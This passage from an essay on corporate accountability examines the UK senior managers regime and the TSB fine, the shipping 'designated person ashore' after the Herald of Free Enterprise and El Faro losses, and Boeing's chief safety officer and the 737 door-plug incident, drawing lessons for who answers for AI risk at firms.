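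Other employees still have their own duties when a senior manager is responsible for an area. Nearly all staff must act with integrity, skill, care and diligence, and banks must certify each year that risk-takers beyond the senior managers are fit to do their jobs.

A bank can still give one duty to two people, and the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which each player would rather the other acted, suggests why that is risky. If the burden of acting rises from a fifth of the benefit to four fifths, the chance that neither acts rises from 4% to 64%, while a sole owner who sees the hazard would still act. Splitting a duty is therefore most dangerous when acting requires a large sacrifice, such as delaying a launch.

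### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament originally planned a harsher system. Under the Banking Reform Act of 2013, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. Ministers announced in October 2015 that they would drop this reversed burden of proof. The regulator must now prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

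Suppose regulators investigate ten failures. Records show that the responsible manager was careless in two cases and careful in three, but the other five are unclear. Seven managers would be liable under the reversed burden of proof, but only two under the present rule. The reversed burden would have given managers a strong reason to create evidence of care, whether or not they took more of it. The present rule protects careful managers who kept poor records, but also some careless ones.

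### What bankers told their regulator

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and individual senior managers, and about 120 firms answered. About 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Some firms gave examples, such as better handovers between executives and clearer duties for the board. In a separate internal survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

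These answers are weak evidence. The firms were replying to their regulator, the PRA, which advised some caution for that reason. Each firm's respondents worked in the unit that implemented the regime, so they were partly assessing their own work. They were also judging the whole industry, most of which they could not observe.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The sample's size is a smaller concern than its honesty, since a well-chosen sample of 120 can be informative if people answer truthfully. But all of Reid's own interviewees asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive, so firms may not have been fully frank with the PRA.

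The evaluation also cites a survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, and by 2019 the share had risen to 66%. Employees have less reason than the people who run the regime to exaggerate its success. However, the group of employees surveyed changed over time, and there was no comparison group. The figures on pay are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents for which they cut somebody's bonus, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to these cuts.

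None of this evidence measures crowding out. The closest survey question was whether individual duties complement the board's collective responsibility. Most firms thought they did, though a few reported some tension. The PRA saw no trend towards a two-tier board, in which members with personal duties have a different status from the rest, though some directors had feared one.

There seems to be no statistical comparison of how banks behaved before and after the regime began in 2016. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) is a legal study that treats the regime as a move from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. A statistical comparison would be hard to do because all British banks joined at the same time, leaving none outside the regime to compare them with. Most other financial firms joined only in December 2019,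 but they do different business, and the pandemic began a few months later.

### Investigations and fines

Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investifations into 26 individuals. The cases it had finished by then mostly concerned breaches of older rules. The FCA had more under way. On 27 April 2022 it had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes. Many investigations end without a penalty, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often regulators punish people. The best-known early penalty came in 2018, when the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

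Banks seldom report disciplining their senior managers. They must notify the regulator when they discipline staff for breaking the conduct rules, and in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers. With roughly 7,850 senior manager posts, that is about one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the total modest. It may be low because senior managers behaved well or because banks dealt with problems quietly.

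### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to Sabadell's own system. That October, TSB hired Carlos Abarca as chief information officer. Until then, he had run SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that would build and operate the new system.

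According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. He and another senior manager shared the duty to follow the PRA's outsourcing rules, but he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. His job therefore included checking the work of a company he had recently led.

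Warnings did reach senior people. Abarca was instrumental in TSB's decision to postpone the migration, which had been planned for November 2017. In October 2017 the chief risk officer reported to the board that TSB still could not understand the risks in SABIS's service, which depended on 85 other suppliers. The same month, executives including Abarca reported faults in the few services that TSB had already moved. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the principles TSB had adopted to make the migration safer, but TSB kept to that date.

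On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident of being ready. It had asked its four critical suppliers for assurances only the day before, and one had not yet replied. SABIS did not pass the assurances on to TSB at the time, and all but one carried caveats about unfinished work. Abarca nevertheless told the board in a statement dated 17 April that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". This took up one paragraph of a 972-page memo, and the board's papers did not include the letter.

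TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking all failed, and returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

Abarca had several easy ways to learn more. He could have asked to see the suppliers' assurances and requested a new letter from SABIS after it finished its outstanding tests on 17 April. When the first services ran into trouble months earlier, he could have ordered a formal reassessment of SABIS. He could also have given the board the original letter with its caveats, or refused to sign his statement. The decision to migrate was not his alone, but the board would have found it awkward to go ahead without the signature of the executive in charge.

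These steps might not have prevented the failure. Its direct causes were mostly configuration, capacity and coding problems, and SABIS might have answered a second request with another letter expressing confidence. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, which is a weaker claim than saying he caused it.

The PRA calculated his fine from his income of £777,357 in the tax year before the failure:

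15% × £777,357 ≈ £116,600

£116,600 less 30% for settling = £81,620

The PRA's fine on TSB's former information head was about a tenth of his annual income. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in redress, as Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, stepped down in September 2018, but the regulators do not appear to have fined him or any other TSB executive.

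The penalty looks fair if one considers only Abarca, because he had a clear written duty and the standing to ask questions, and the PRA faulted him for specific omissions. TSB's fines were about 600 times as large as his, so the regulators did not treat the failure as his alone. The penalty looks less fair beside the treatment of his colleagues, since other executives and the board had also received warnings, and Sabadell had wanted the migration from the start. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's account of how much was his fault.

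The case also involved something close to crowding out. The PRA found that TSB's executives and board relied on Abarca to vouch for SABIS. Any of them could have asked for the letter, which was in a shared data room, but they accepted his paragraph about it. Nobody can know whether they would have checked more carefully if they had all shared the duty, though the Commission's findings about banks before 2013 are a reason to doubt it.

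### Objections and reforms

Critics say personal liability produces defensive paperwork. At TSB, executives completed a grid of questions about readiness, consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and every department head except Abarca signed an identically worded statement. A big computer project would generate much of this paperwork under any law. Defenders can also point out that the PRA fined Abarca because he relied on a signed confirmation without checking what it was based on. But managers who cannot tell what a regulator will consider reasonable will probably collect more signatures anyway.

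Another complaint is that approvals slow down appointments, although banks can fill an unexpected vacancy for up to 12 weeks without approval. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone, which could mean that the process achieves little. The PRA responds that firms screen candidates first and can withdraw weak ones before a decision. Most firms said they could still recruit the people they needed, though some found it hard to attract technology specialists from outside finance. Others worried that banks would avoid risk by choosing candidates who resembled their predecessors.

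The PRA answers concerns about the small number of penalties by saying that it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. In its letters to banks, it increasingly asks them to name the senior manager who will deal with a particular risk. This can change behaviour without a fine, provided that managers believe a fine is possible. The five years between TSB's failure and Abarca's penalty probably weakened that belief.

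The government has sided with the critics on cost. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) aimed to reduce the burden on firms while keeping standards high, and noted that regulators were already deciding applications faster. Its proposals included removing the certification rules for less senior staff from legislation so that regulators could write lighter ones, though banks would still have to name their senior managers.

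### Who answers for a bank's AI

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised regulators for what Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) describes as a "wait and see" approach. The Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the guidance should also explain who is accountable when AI causes harm and how much assurance regulators expect from senior managers. Assurance is difficult for an executive who cannot fully understand a model and needs to know what would count as a reasonable step in supervising it.

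The FCA has preferred to explain existing duties rather than create new ones. In January 2026 it launched the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which left the regime unchanged. But in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices in areas including governance and accountability. It found weak oversight and unclear accountability at firms, according to the press release reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement to follow, after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. But in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the paper does little to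 clarify what the FCA expects. If he is right, the Committee still does not have the answer it wanted on senior managers.

In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that can carry out tasks for a firm or its customers. The FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that senior managers cannot escape responsibility for AI in their own area by pointing to the head of technology or risk.

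The British system is nearly the opposite of putting one executive in charge of AI risk. It should limit the crowding out of other managers' diligence, because the head of lending still answers for a lending model even if the bank also has an AI specialist. The approach works best when a risk falls within one department. If an AI company's model could help somebody make a biological weapon, that risk would not clearly fall within sales, research or security, so a company that copied the British system would still have to decide which executive was responsible for it.

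## The designated person ashore in shipping

Unlike British banks, which divide their risks among many executives, shipping companies must name someone in the office whose job covers safety on every ship and who can take a problem at sea straight to the top of the company. International rules have required this "designated person ashore" since 1998, making it one of the longest-running examples of a post created mainly for escalation. The loss of the cargo ship El Faro in 2015 suggests that the post achieves little when its holder is too busy to follow the ships and the crew cannot easily call.

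### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck as the ship gathered speed, and it capsized within minutes. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives the death toll as 193. The government set up MAIB as a result of the inquiry into the disaster.

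The assistant bosun was supposed to close the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was the last person on the vehicle deck, but he left the doors open because he had never considered closing them part of his duties. Under a company instruction, the officer who loaded that deck had to make sure the doors were secure, but the company also expected him on the bridge before departure. Officers had therefore come to think it was enough to see somebody heading for the controls. That night the chief officer thought he had seen the assistant bosun on his way there. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and his standing orders allowed him to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem.

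Closing the doors was one crew member's job, and the bosun walked past them partly for that reason, a clear example of crowding out. The checks on that crew member also failed, because each person took silence or a glimpse of a colleague as evidence that the job was done.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer, but he criticized the managers ashore at least as strongly. He wrote that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. The directors had not considered what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. When senior captains asked for clearer definitions of officers' roles in 1986, a director told them he preferred to let the roles evolve.

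Captains had also asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, since another of the company's ferries had already sailed with its doors open. Managers treated the idea as a joke, and one asked whether the captains also needed an indicator to show that the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster. The warnings had reached the office, so the captains needed someone there who would take them seriously and could get funding.

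Eight months before the capsizing, the British government had recommended, but not yet required, that every shipping company designate a person ashore to monitor the safety of its ships.

### What the Code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Safety Management Code in 1993. The Code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998, and for most other large cargo ships in 2002. It requires each company to have a safety management system, a set of written procedures for running its ships, dealing with emergencies, reporting accidents and auditing its own work. According to AFCAN, an association of French ship captains, the British delegation kept the designated person in the Code during negotiations between governments.

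In one short section, the Code requires each company to designate a "person or persons" ashore, with direct access to the highest level of management, to provide a link between the company and those on board. Those designated must monitor the safety and pollution-prevention aspects of each ship's operation and ensure that ships get adequate resources and support from shore. AFCAN takes "highest level" to include whoever makes the financial decisions. That seems right, because many warnings from a ship are in effect requests to spend money.

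| Subject | What the Code requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A direct route to top management | Whether top managers must reply or act |
| Monitoring | Oversight of safety on each ship | Whether anyone follows a ship's position and the weather |
| Resources | The designated person ensures that ships have enough | Whether that person has a budget |
| Stop authority | None for the designated person | Whether that person can keep a ship in port |
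| Workload | Company support for the post | How many ships and other jobs its holder has |

The Code gives the captain overriding authority over safety decisions, with good reason. The captain can see the conditions, and a manager who could overrule the captain might use that power to keep a ship on schedule. But this offers no protection when the captain is wrong. A designated person who thinks a ship is heading into danger can question the captain or call the chief executive, but the Code gives them no power to order the ship to turn round.

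The Code also does little to ensure that the post goes to someone senior. In its guidance, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency tells companies to give the designated person the authority and resources the role needs, and recommends someone with long experience of operating ships. It also acknowledges that the regulations do not state who the person should be or what qualifications they must have. The IMO later issued guidance on qualifications, but a company can still appoint a middle manager whose direct access to the chief executive is mostly a formality.

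### Who was watching El Faro

El Faro, a 40-year-old American cargo ship, left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015, as Tropical Storm Joaquin was strengthening near the Bahamas. The captain changed his route slightly but still sailed almost directly into what became a major hurricane. The ship sank on the morning of 1 October, killing all 33 people aboard. The fullest account is *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

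TOTE Services, the ship's operator, had a designated person, as the Code requires. He was also its manager of safety and operations. He wrote safety policies, ran internal audits, enforced the drug and alcohol policy, reviewed permits for welding, submitted accident reports and was on call 24 hours a day. He was responsible for 14 active ships and 10 inactive ones. TOTE considered hiring an assistant for him but moved some of his duties to other staff instead. He was a captain and so could have advised other captains, but the NTSB found that he was overwhelmed with other duties. The director who stood in for him was spending 85% of his own time on new ships.

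Nobody at TOTE was following El Faro's position or comparing it with the storm's. The designated person testified that the company had not assigned anyone to monitor tropical weather, and that it knew where its ships were "at times" from their noon reports. A vice president did not know whether anybody tracked the ships. When investigators asked the engineer responsible for El Faro who reviewed its position reports, he replied, "I don't believe anyone does that, sir."

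The office did know about the hurricane. On 30 September the captain wrote in his noon report that he was taking precautions for Joaquin. He also emailed a summary of the weather and asked to take a longer, more sheltered route on the way home. A director approved the request, but nobody asked about the route the captain was already on.

Five weeks earlier, the designated person had sent every ship a safety alert about Hurricane Danny, with its position and forecast track. When Tropical Storm Erika followed, he asked El Faro's captain for a detailed plan and daily updates, and the captain took a detour that added 160 nautical miles. Managers explained the difference by saying that Danny and Erika had threatened the company's terminals, whereas Joaquin was not expected to. The alerts seem to have depended on the danger to property ashore, which does not reliably indicate the danger at sea.

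TOTE's other managers relied on the captain. The director of marine safety confirmed that nobody ashore formally oversaw navigation and said, "We depend on the captains to take on that role." None of the managers' testimony suggests that they relaxed because they thought the designated person was tracking the storm. If there was crowding out at TOTE, the captain's authority probably caused more of it than the designated person's title.

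TOTE once employed port captains, who oversaw ships from shore, but it dropped them from its commercial fleet in a reorganisation in 2012 and 2013. A former designated person told investigators that TOTE had deliberately stopped helping captains to plan for and avoid storms. In *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the US Coast Guard's commandant called that decision "irresponsible and inexcusable".

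### The warnings on board

During the night, the third mate and then the second mate called the captain in his quarters to warn him about the storm and suggest a safer course. He stayed below and kept to his route. A link to the shore might have helped settle this kind of disagreement, but neither mate contacted the designated person.

The designated person's number was on notices around the ship, as was the address of an online reporting tool. But the only phone the crew could use was on the bridge, and they needed the captain's permission. The mates stood watch within reach of it, so distance was probably less of an obstacle than custom and the fear that going over the captain's head in the middle of the night would hurt their careers. AI companies that let staff report concerns privately, as Anthropic does through its Responsible Scaling Officer, also have to make sure that the person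 complained about does not control the channel.

Even a call from the designated person might have failed, since he had no weather-routing service to consult and no power to change the ship's course. But he could have asked the captain to look at the latest forecast, which was already on board. The NTSB found that the captain had been relying on older weather data.

### The captain's last calls

By the time the captain called, the ship was flooding and its engine had stopped. He left the designated person a voicemail at 6:59 a.m., then rang the company's emergency call centre, which connected the two men at 7:06. The captain reported a heavy list and water in a hold. He said the crew was safe and "our safest bet is to stay with the ship".

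They spoke for six minutes. At 7:13 the second mate sent electronic distress alerts, which reached the US Coast Guard two minutes later. The designated person phoned the Coast Guard at 7:24. The captain gave the order to abandon ship at 7:29, and the recording from the bridge ends at 7:39. The post therefore did link the ship to the shore, but only 33 minutes before the recording ended, and the electronic alerts had reached the Coast Guard before the designated person phoned.

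The captain of the El Faro never told the designated person that he had changed his mind about staying with the ship. The Coast Guard's board of investigation found that, as a result, rescuers learned later that the crew was abandoning ship (conclusions reproduced in The Maritime Executive, *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*, 2017). The delay is unlikely to have cost lives, since the hurricane kept rescue aircraft away from the area.

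### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB attributed the sinking mainly to the captain, who did too little to avoid the hurricane, used outdated weather information and mustered the crew too late. It also found that TOTE's poor oversight and inadequate safety management system contributed. The system listed heavy weather as a danger but had no checklist for it, and the company's audits missed the gap. The designated person both wrote safety policies and ran the internal audits, so he was partly checking his own work. The three lines model separates those jobs to prevent this.

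The NTSB wanted designated persons to monitor their ships throughout each voyage, a more specific duty than any in the Code. One person cannot do this for 14 active ships while also reviewing welding permits. The board recommended that TOTE set up a formal process for tracking ships and give captains independent advice on routes.

The Coast Guard's investigators wanted crews to have an anonymous way to reach the designated person or the Coast Guard from sea. They also wanted the Coast Guard to ensure that companies specify the designated person's duties, authority and qualifications. The commandant agreed with the aim of the first proposal but said existing rules already gave crews adequate ways to contact the shore, if companies followed them. He considered the Code and the IMO's guidance clear enough on the second, but promised further guidance on safety management systems. His answer on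 reporting is hard to accept, because El Faro's crew had the number and the rules had not stopped the company from leaving the phone under the captain's control.

### Legal exposure

After the Herald disaster, prosecutors charged the ferry company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in 1990. To convict the company under English law, prosecutors had to show that somebody senior enough to represent it was personally guilty. They could not, because the company's failings were spread across too many people.

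A designated person makes that defence harder to use. Once a captain has reported a danger to someone with direct access to senior management, directors cannot easily plead ignorance, and if they never heard of it, a court may ask why. This gives a company good reason to act on reports. It may also tempt a badly run company to discourage written reports, or to choose a designated person who will not press concerns.

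The designated person may also face prosecution. British regulations place duties on them personally and make it an offence to breach those duties. After the cruise ship Costa Concordia capsized off Italy in 2012, the company's crisis coordinator, who had spoken to the captain by phone during the emergency, accepted a sentence of two years and ten months. His job overlapped with a designated person's emergency duties. People in the industry reasonably worry that such cases will deter good candidates, particularly because the Code makes designated persons responsible for monitoring ships but gives them no power to stop one.

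Nothing similar followed the loss of El Faro. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended penalising TOTE but not prosecuting anyone, according to FreightWaves' *USCG report blames El Faro sinking on vessel captain, crew and owner*. The violations it lists include breaches of rest-hour rules, failure to follow emergency procedures and unreported repairs. The list does not include the failure to track the storm, which probably mattered more than any unreported repair.

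### Whether the post has made ships safer

Shipping has become much safer since the Code took effect. The world's fleet lost more than 200 large ships a year in the 1990s, compared with a few dozen a year recently. But satellite navigation, weather forecasts, ship design and port inspections all improved over the same period, so the fall cannot be credited to the Code alone.

The Code's staggered start offers a better test. Tankers had to comply four years before container ships, so a researcher could compare how their accident rates changed between 1998 and 2002, much as economists compared banks before and after Dodd-Frank. The comparison would be imperfect, because tankers also faced new rules on double hulls. It also could not isolate the designated person's effect, because the Code introduced written procedures, audits and accident reporting on each ship on the same day. No published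 study seems to have separated these effects.

Evidence from people who work under the Code is mixed. An expert group that advised the IMO in the mid-2000s found benefits at companies that had embraced the Code, though those companies may have been more careful to begin with. The group also wanted less paperwork. In a study published in 2012, the maritime researcher Syamantak Bhattacharya interviewed managers and seafarers in the tanker trade and found that the two groups saw the Code very differently. Seafarers on insecure contracts were reluctant to report incidents because they feared for their jobs. A direct line to the chief executive is of limited use if the designated person hears only what crews feel safe reporting. There are few good surveys of designated persons' workload and independence.

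The most useful comparison may come from the NTSB's El Faro investigation, which surveyed nine other companies that ran similar ships, sailed similar routes or operated in heavy weather. All nine gave their captains a weather-routing service, eight discussed the weather with them, and most had somebody who actively followed their ships' movements. The sample is small and the companies described their own practices. Still, TOTE also had a designated person, so it differed from these companies in the staff and services that supported the captain.

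## Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer

Unlike El Faro's designated person, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer has a large staff, a seat among the company's top executives and regular access to a board committee. Boeing created the post in January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Three years later, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Boeing and its regulator had known for years that workers struggled with the procedure meant to prevent this.

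### Safety duties before the post

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the divisions whose aircraft they designed, and the board had no permanent safety committee.

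Boeing had also been slow to adopt a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling hazards like the one shipping companies must have. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, asked the industry about requiring one. Boeing replied that the benefits to its own safety and compliance were "expected to be small", according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in 2024. In 2015 Boeing agreed to introduce a system as part of a settlement with the FAA.

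Much of the reorganisation came before the new post. In 2019 the board created its Aerospace Safety Committee, and Boeing put all 50,000 of its engineers under the chief engineer. It also set up a product safety organisation whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and the committee.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the crashes. His mid-level job involved checking simulators and recommending to the FAA what pilots' training and manuals should cover. Prosecutors accused him of hiding that engineers had extended MCAS to work at low speeds. FlightGlobal's *Former Boeing pilot found not guilty of defrauding US government* reports that they charged him with six counts of fraud, four of which went to trial. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four, less than two hours after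 the two sides finished presenting their cases.

The most damaging evidence was a 2016 message in which Forkner told a colleague he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He had just seen what looked like MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. A Boeing test pilot testified that this was a simulator fault. A senior engineer testified that he had later confirmed the change to MCAS to Forkner by phone, but the defence said there was no record of the call. Boeing's engineering department had also kept sending Forkner's group a document that left out the change. According to the Seattle Times article republished as AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, others at Boeing certainly knew about the change, but none pointed out its significance to the FAA or the airlines.

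The case resembles the failed prosecution after the Herald of Free Enterprise, in which knowledge was spread across too many people. At Boeing, the blame fell on the employee who dealt with the regulator and had written embarrassing messages. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises prosecutors for pursuing him while senior officers and directors escaped. The Justice Department had explicitly cleared Boeing's senior management in its January 2021 settlement with the company. However, the board had already removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019.

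If Boeing had put a senior executive in charge of safety, prosecutors would not necessarily have charged that person instead of Forkner. They charged Forkner with deception, and an executive who had never heard of the low-speed change could not have concealed it. The lack of such an executive probably mattered more before the crashes, when nobody senior had the specific job of checking that the simulators and manuals matched the engineers' description of the aircraft.

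### What the officer controls

Boeing named Mike Delaney, a long-serving engineering executive, as its first chief aerospace safety officer on 13 January 2021. Less than a week earlier, in a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, it had promised to strengthen its internal safety oversight (Bloomberg News, *Boeing Creates Chief Safety Officer Job in Wake of Max Crashes*, 2021). Delaney joined the executive council and took charge of the safety organisation that Boeing had set up during the 737 Max crisis.

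Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022) describes an office separate from daily business operations. It also describes weekly reviews of safety reports, attended by the heads of Boeing's divisions, the chief engineer and FAA staff. These reviews gave the officer a regular way to raise hazards with people who could fix them.

At first the officer was less senior than the title suggests. He reported to the chief engineer, although he also gave regular reports to the board and its safety committee. By the time Don Ruhmann succeeded Delaney in March 2025, the officer reported directly to the chief executive, according to UK Aviation News' *Boeing appoints new chief aerospace safety officer*.

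The office includes a unit of more than 1,000 employees who inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing pays these employees, but they must act independently of the company when they do the FAA's work.

Boeing does not list the power to halt a production line or delay a delivery among the officer's powers. Delaney was responsible for safety strategy, practices and culture, which does not necessarily include that power. Members of the delegated unit can hold up an aircraft by refusing an approval, but their authority to do so comes from the FAA.

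### The accountable executive

The FAA's rules on safety management systems require a company to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls its money and staff, and is ultimately responsible for its safety performance. The executive appoints other managers to coordinate the system, help identify hazards, monitor whether precautions work and report back, but cannot hand them ultimate responsibility for safety. Managers elsewhere in the company are still responsible for safety in their own areas.

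The rules have covered airlines since 2015. The FAA extended them to manufacturers in 2024 and gave Boeing until 2027 to comply. Boeing's voluntary system already had the same structure, with the chief executive as the accountable executive and the safety officer reporting separately to the board.

A specialist responsible for a risk may have to persuade somebody else to pay for a repair or accept a delay, as the designated person ashore does. An accountable executive can approve both, and cannot claim that safety was the specialist's job. But the same executive is also responsible for deliveries and profits, and works a long way from the factory floor. The safety officer can report separately to the board, which helps with the conflicting responsibilities because directors can hear about a hazard that the chief executive would prefer to play down. This does little about the distance from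 the factory floor unless workers' warnings reach the officer.

### What workers told the expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of safety at Boeing. The review panel, whose members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and elsewhere, began work in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with staff at Boeing and the FAA. Their report, published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA later agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

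The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else over safety culture. Many workers did not know what the safety management system was for, and people at all levels were unaware of the company's safety measures. Employees also doubted that the system would last. Executives had only a small financial reason to care about it, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

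Boeing's manuals set out the duties of people with jobs in the safety management system but mostly left everyone else's duties implied. A mechanic who read them could reasonably have concluded that the system was for specialists. This is the panel's closest evidence of crowding out. But the panel did not measure workers' vigilance before and after 2021, so its findings cannot show that the new post made anyone less careful. Many workers may never have heard of the post.

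Workers were also confused about where to report a concern. Boeing had launched a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns, and managers did not always enter them into the safety management system. A concern raised with a manager might therefore never reach the safety officer. Some managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command, and employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

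Engineers who acted for the FAA faced a different kind of pressure. Boeing had moved their unit into the safety office, which the FAA panel thought had made interference and retaliation less likely. But other Boeing managers could still affect the engineers' pay and their chances of being laid off. Some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Others described changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested. FAA staff also recalled cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the engineers and the FAA's own oversight team.

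The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, and for most findings the panel did not say how many interviewees had described a problem. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which probably made them more guarded. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the changes to the delegated unit had worked, Boeing did not provide any.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier.

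The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the failure to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In September 2023 Boeing staff opened the plug so that a contractor could replace five faulty rivets beside it. They had to remove four bolts to open it, and nobody put them back.

Boeing's rules assigned responsibility for almost every part of this job. The system failed because the later steps depended on a removal record, which lists what workers have taken off an aircraft and what they must do to restore it.

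| Task | Who should have done it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the plug | A member of the door team | Nobody has said who did it, and the team's one experienced person was on leave |
| Write the removal record | Usually the person who opened the plug | Nobody wrote one |
| Close the plug and refit the bolts | A member of the door team | Somebody closed it without the bolts while no door team members were on duty |
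| Inspect the closed plug | A quality inspector, prompted by the record | Nobody inspected it |
| Approve the area for insulation | A quality inspector | The inspector checked the signatures for the rivet work but did not look at the aircraft |

Managers were paying attention to this aircraft mainly because the rivets were holding up other work. Staff escalated the problem twice, until it reached the third tier of factory management. On 17 September a supervisor decided that the job would have to wait because nobody qualified was available. That day, someone also noted in the tracking system that workers needed to write a removal record before removing anything. The plug was open by the next morning anyway. The factory's escalation system could get a stalled job moving, but nobody used it to make sure that the job was safe to start.

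The door team had 24 members, and the experienced one believed he was the only person proficient with every type of 737 door. Workers also rarely opened plugs. Boeing's removal records show that workers at Renton opened them on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and this incident, while the factory was making about 30 aircraft a month. That count would miss any other plug that workers opened without a removal record.

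### Could a central officer have seen it coming?

The safety officer could hardly have noticed that these bolts were missing. The system staff used to follow up on delayed jobs had an entry about a mechanic opening the "door", but its entries were not part of the aircraft's production records. Nobody could tell from the production records that the plug had been opened, because they included no removal record, and insulation and wall panels soon covered the places where the bolts were missing. Airlines later inspected nearly all of the 171 affected planes and found the bolts in place on every plane they checked.

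The wider problem with the instructions for removing parts was much easier to see. They were more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where workers did not need a record than cases where they did. Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times since 2013. They came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, and Boeing itself had disclosed nine of them. Employees also filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instructions between January 2019 and April 2024, although some may have come after the accident.

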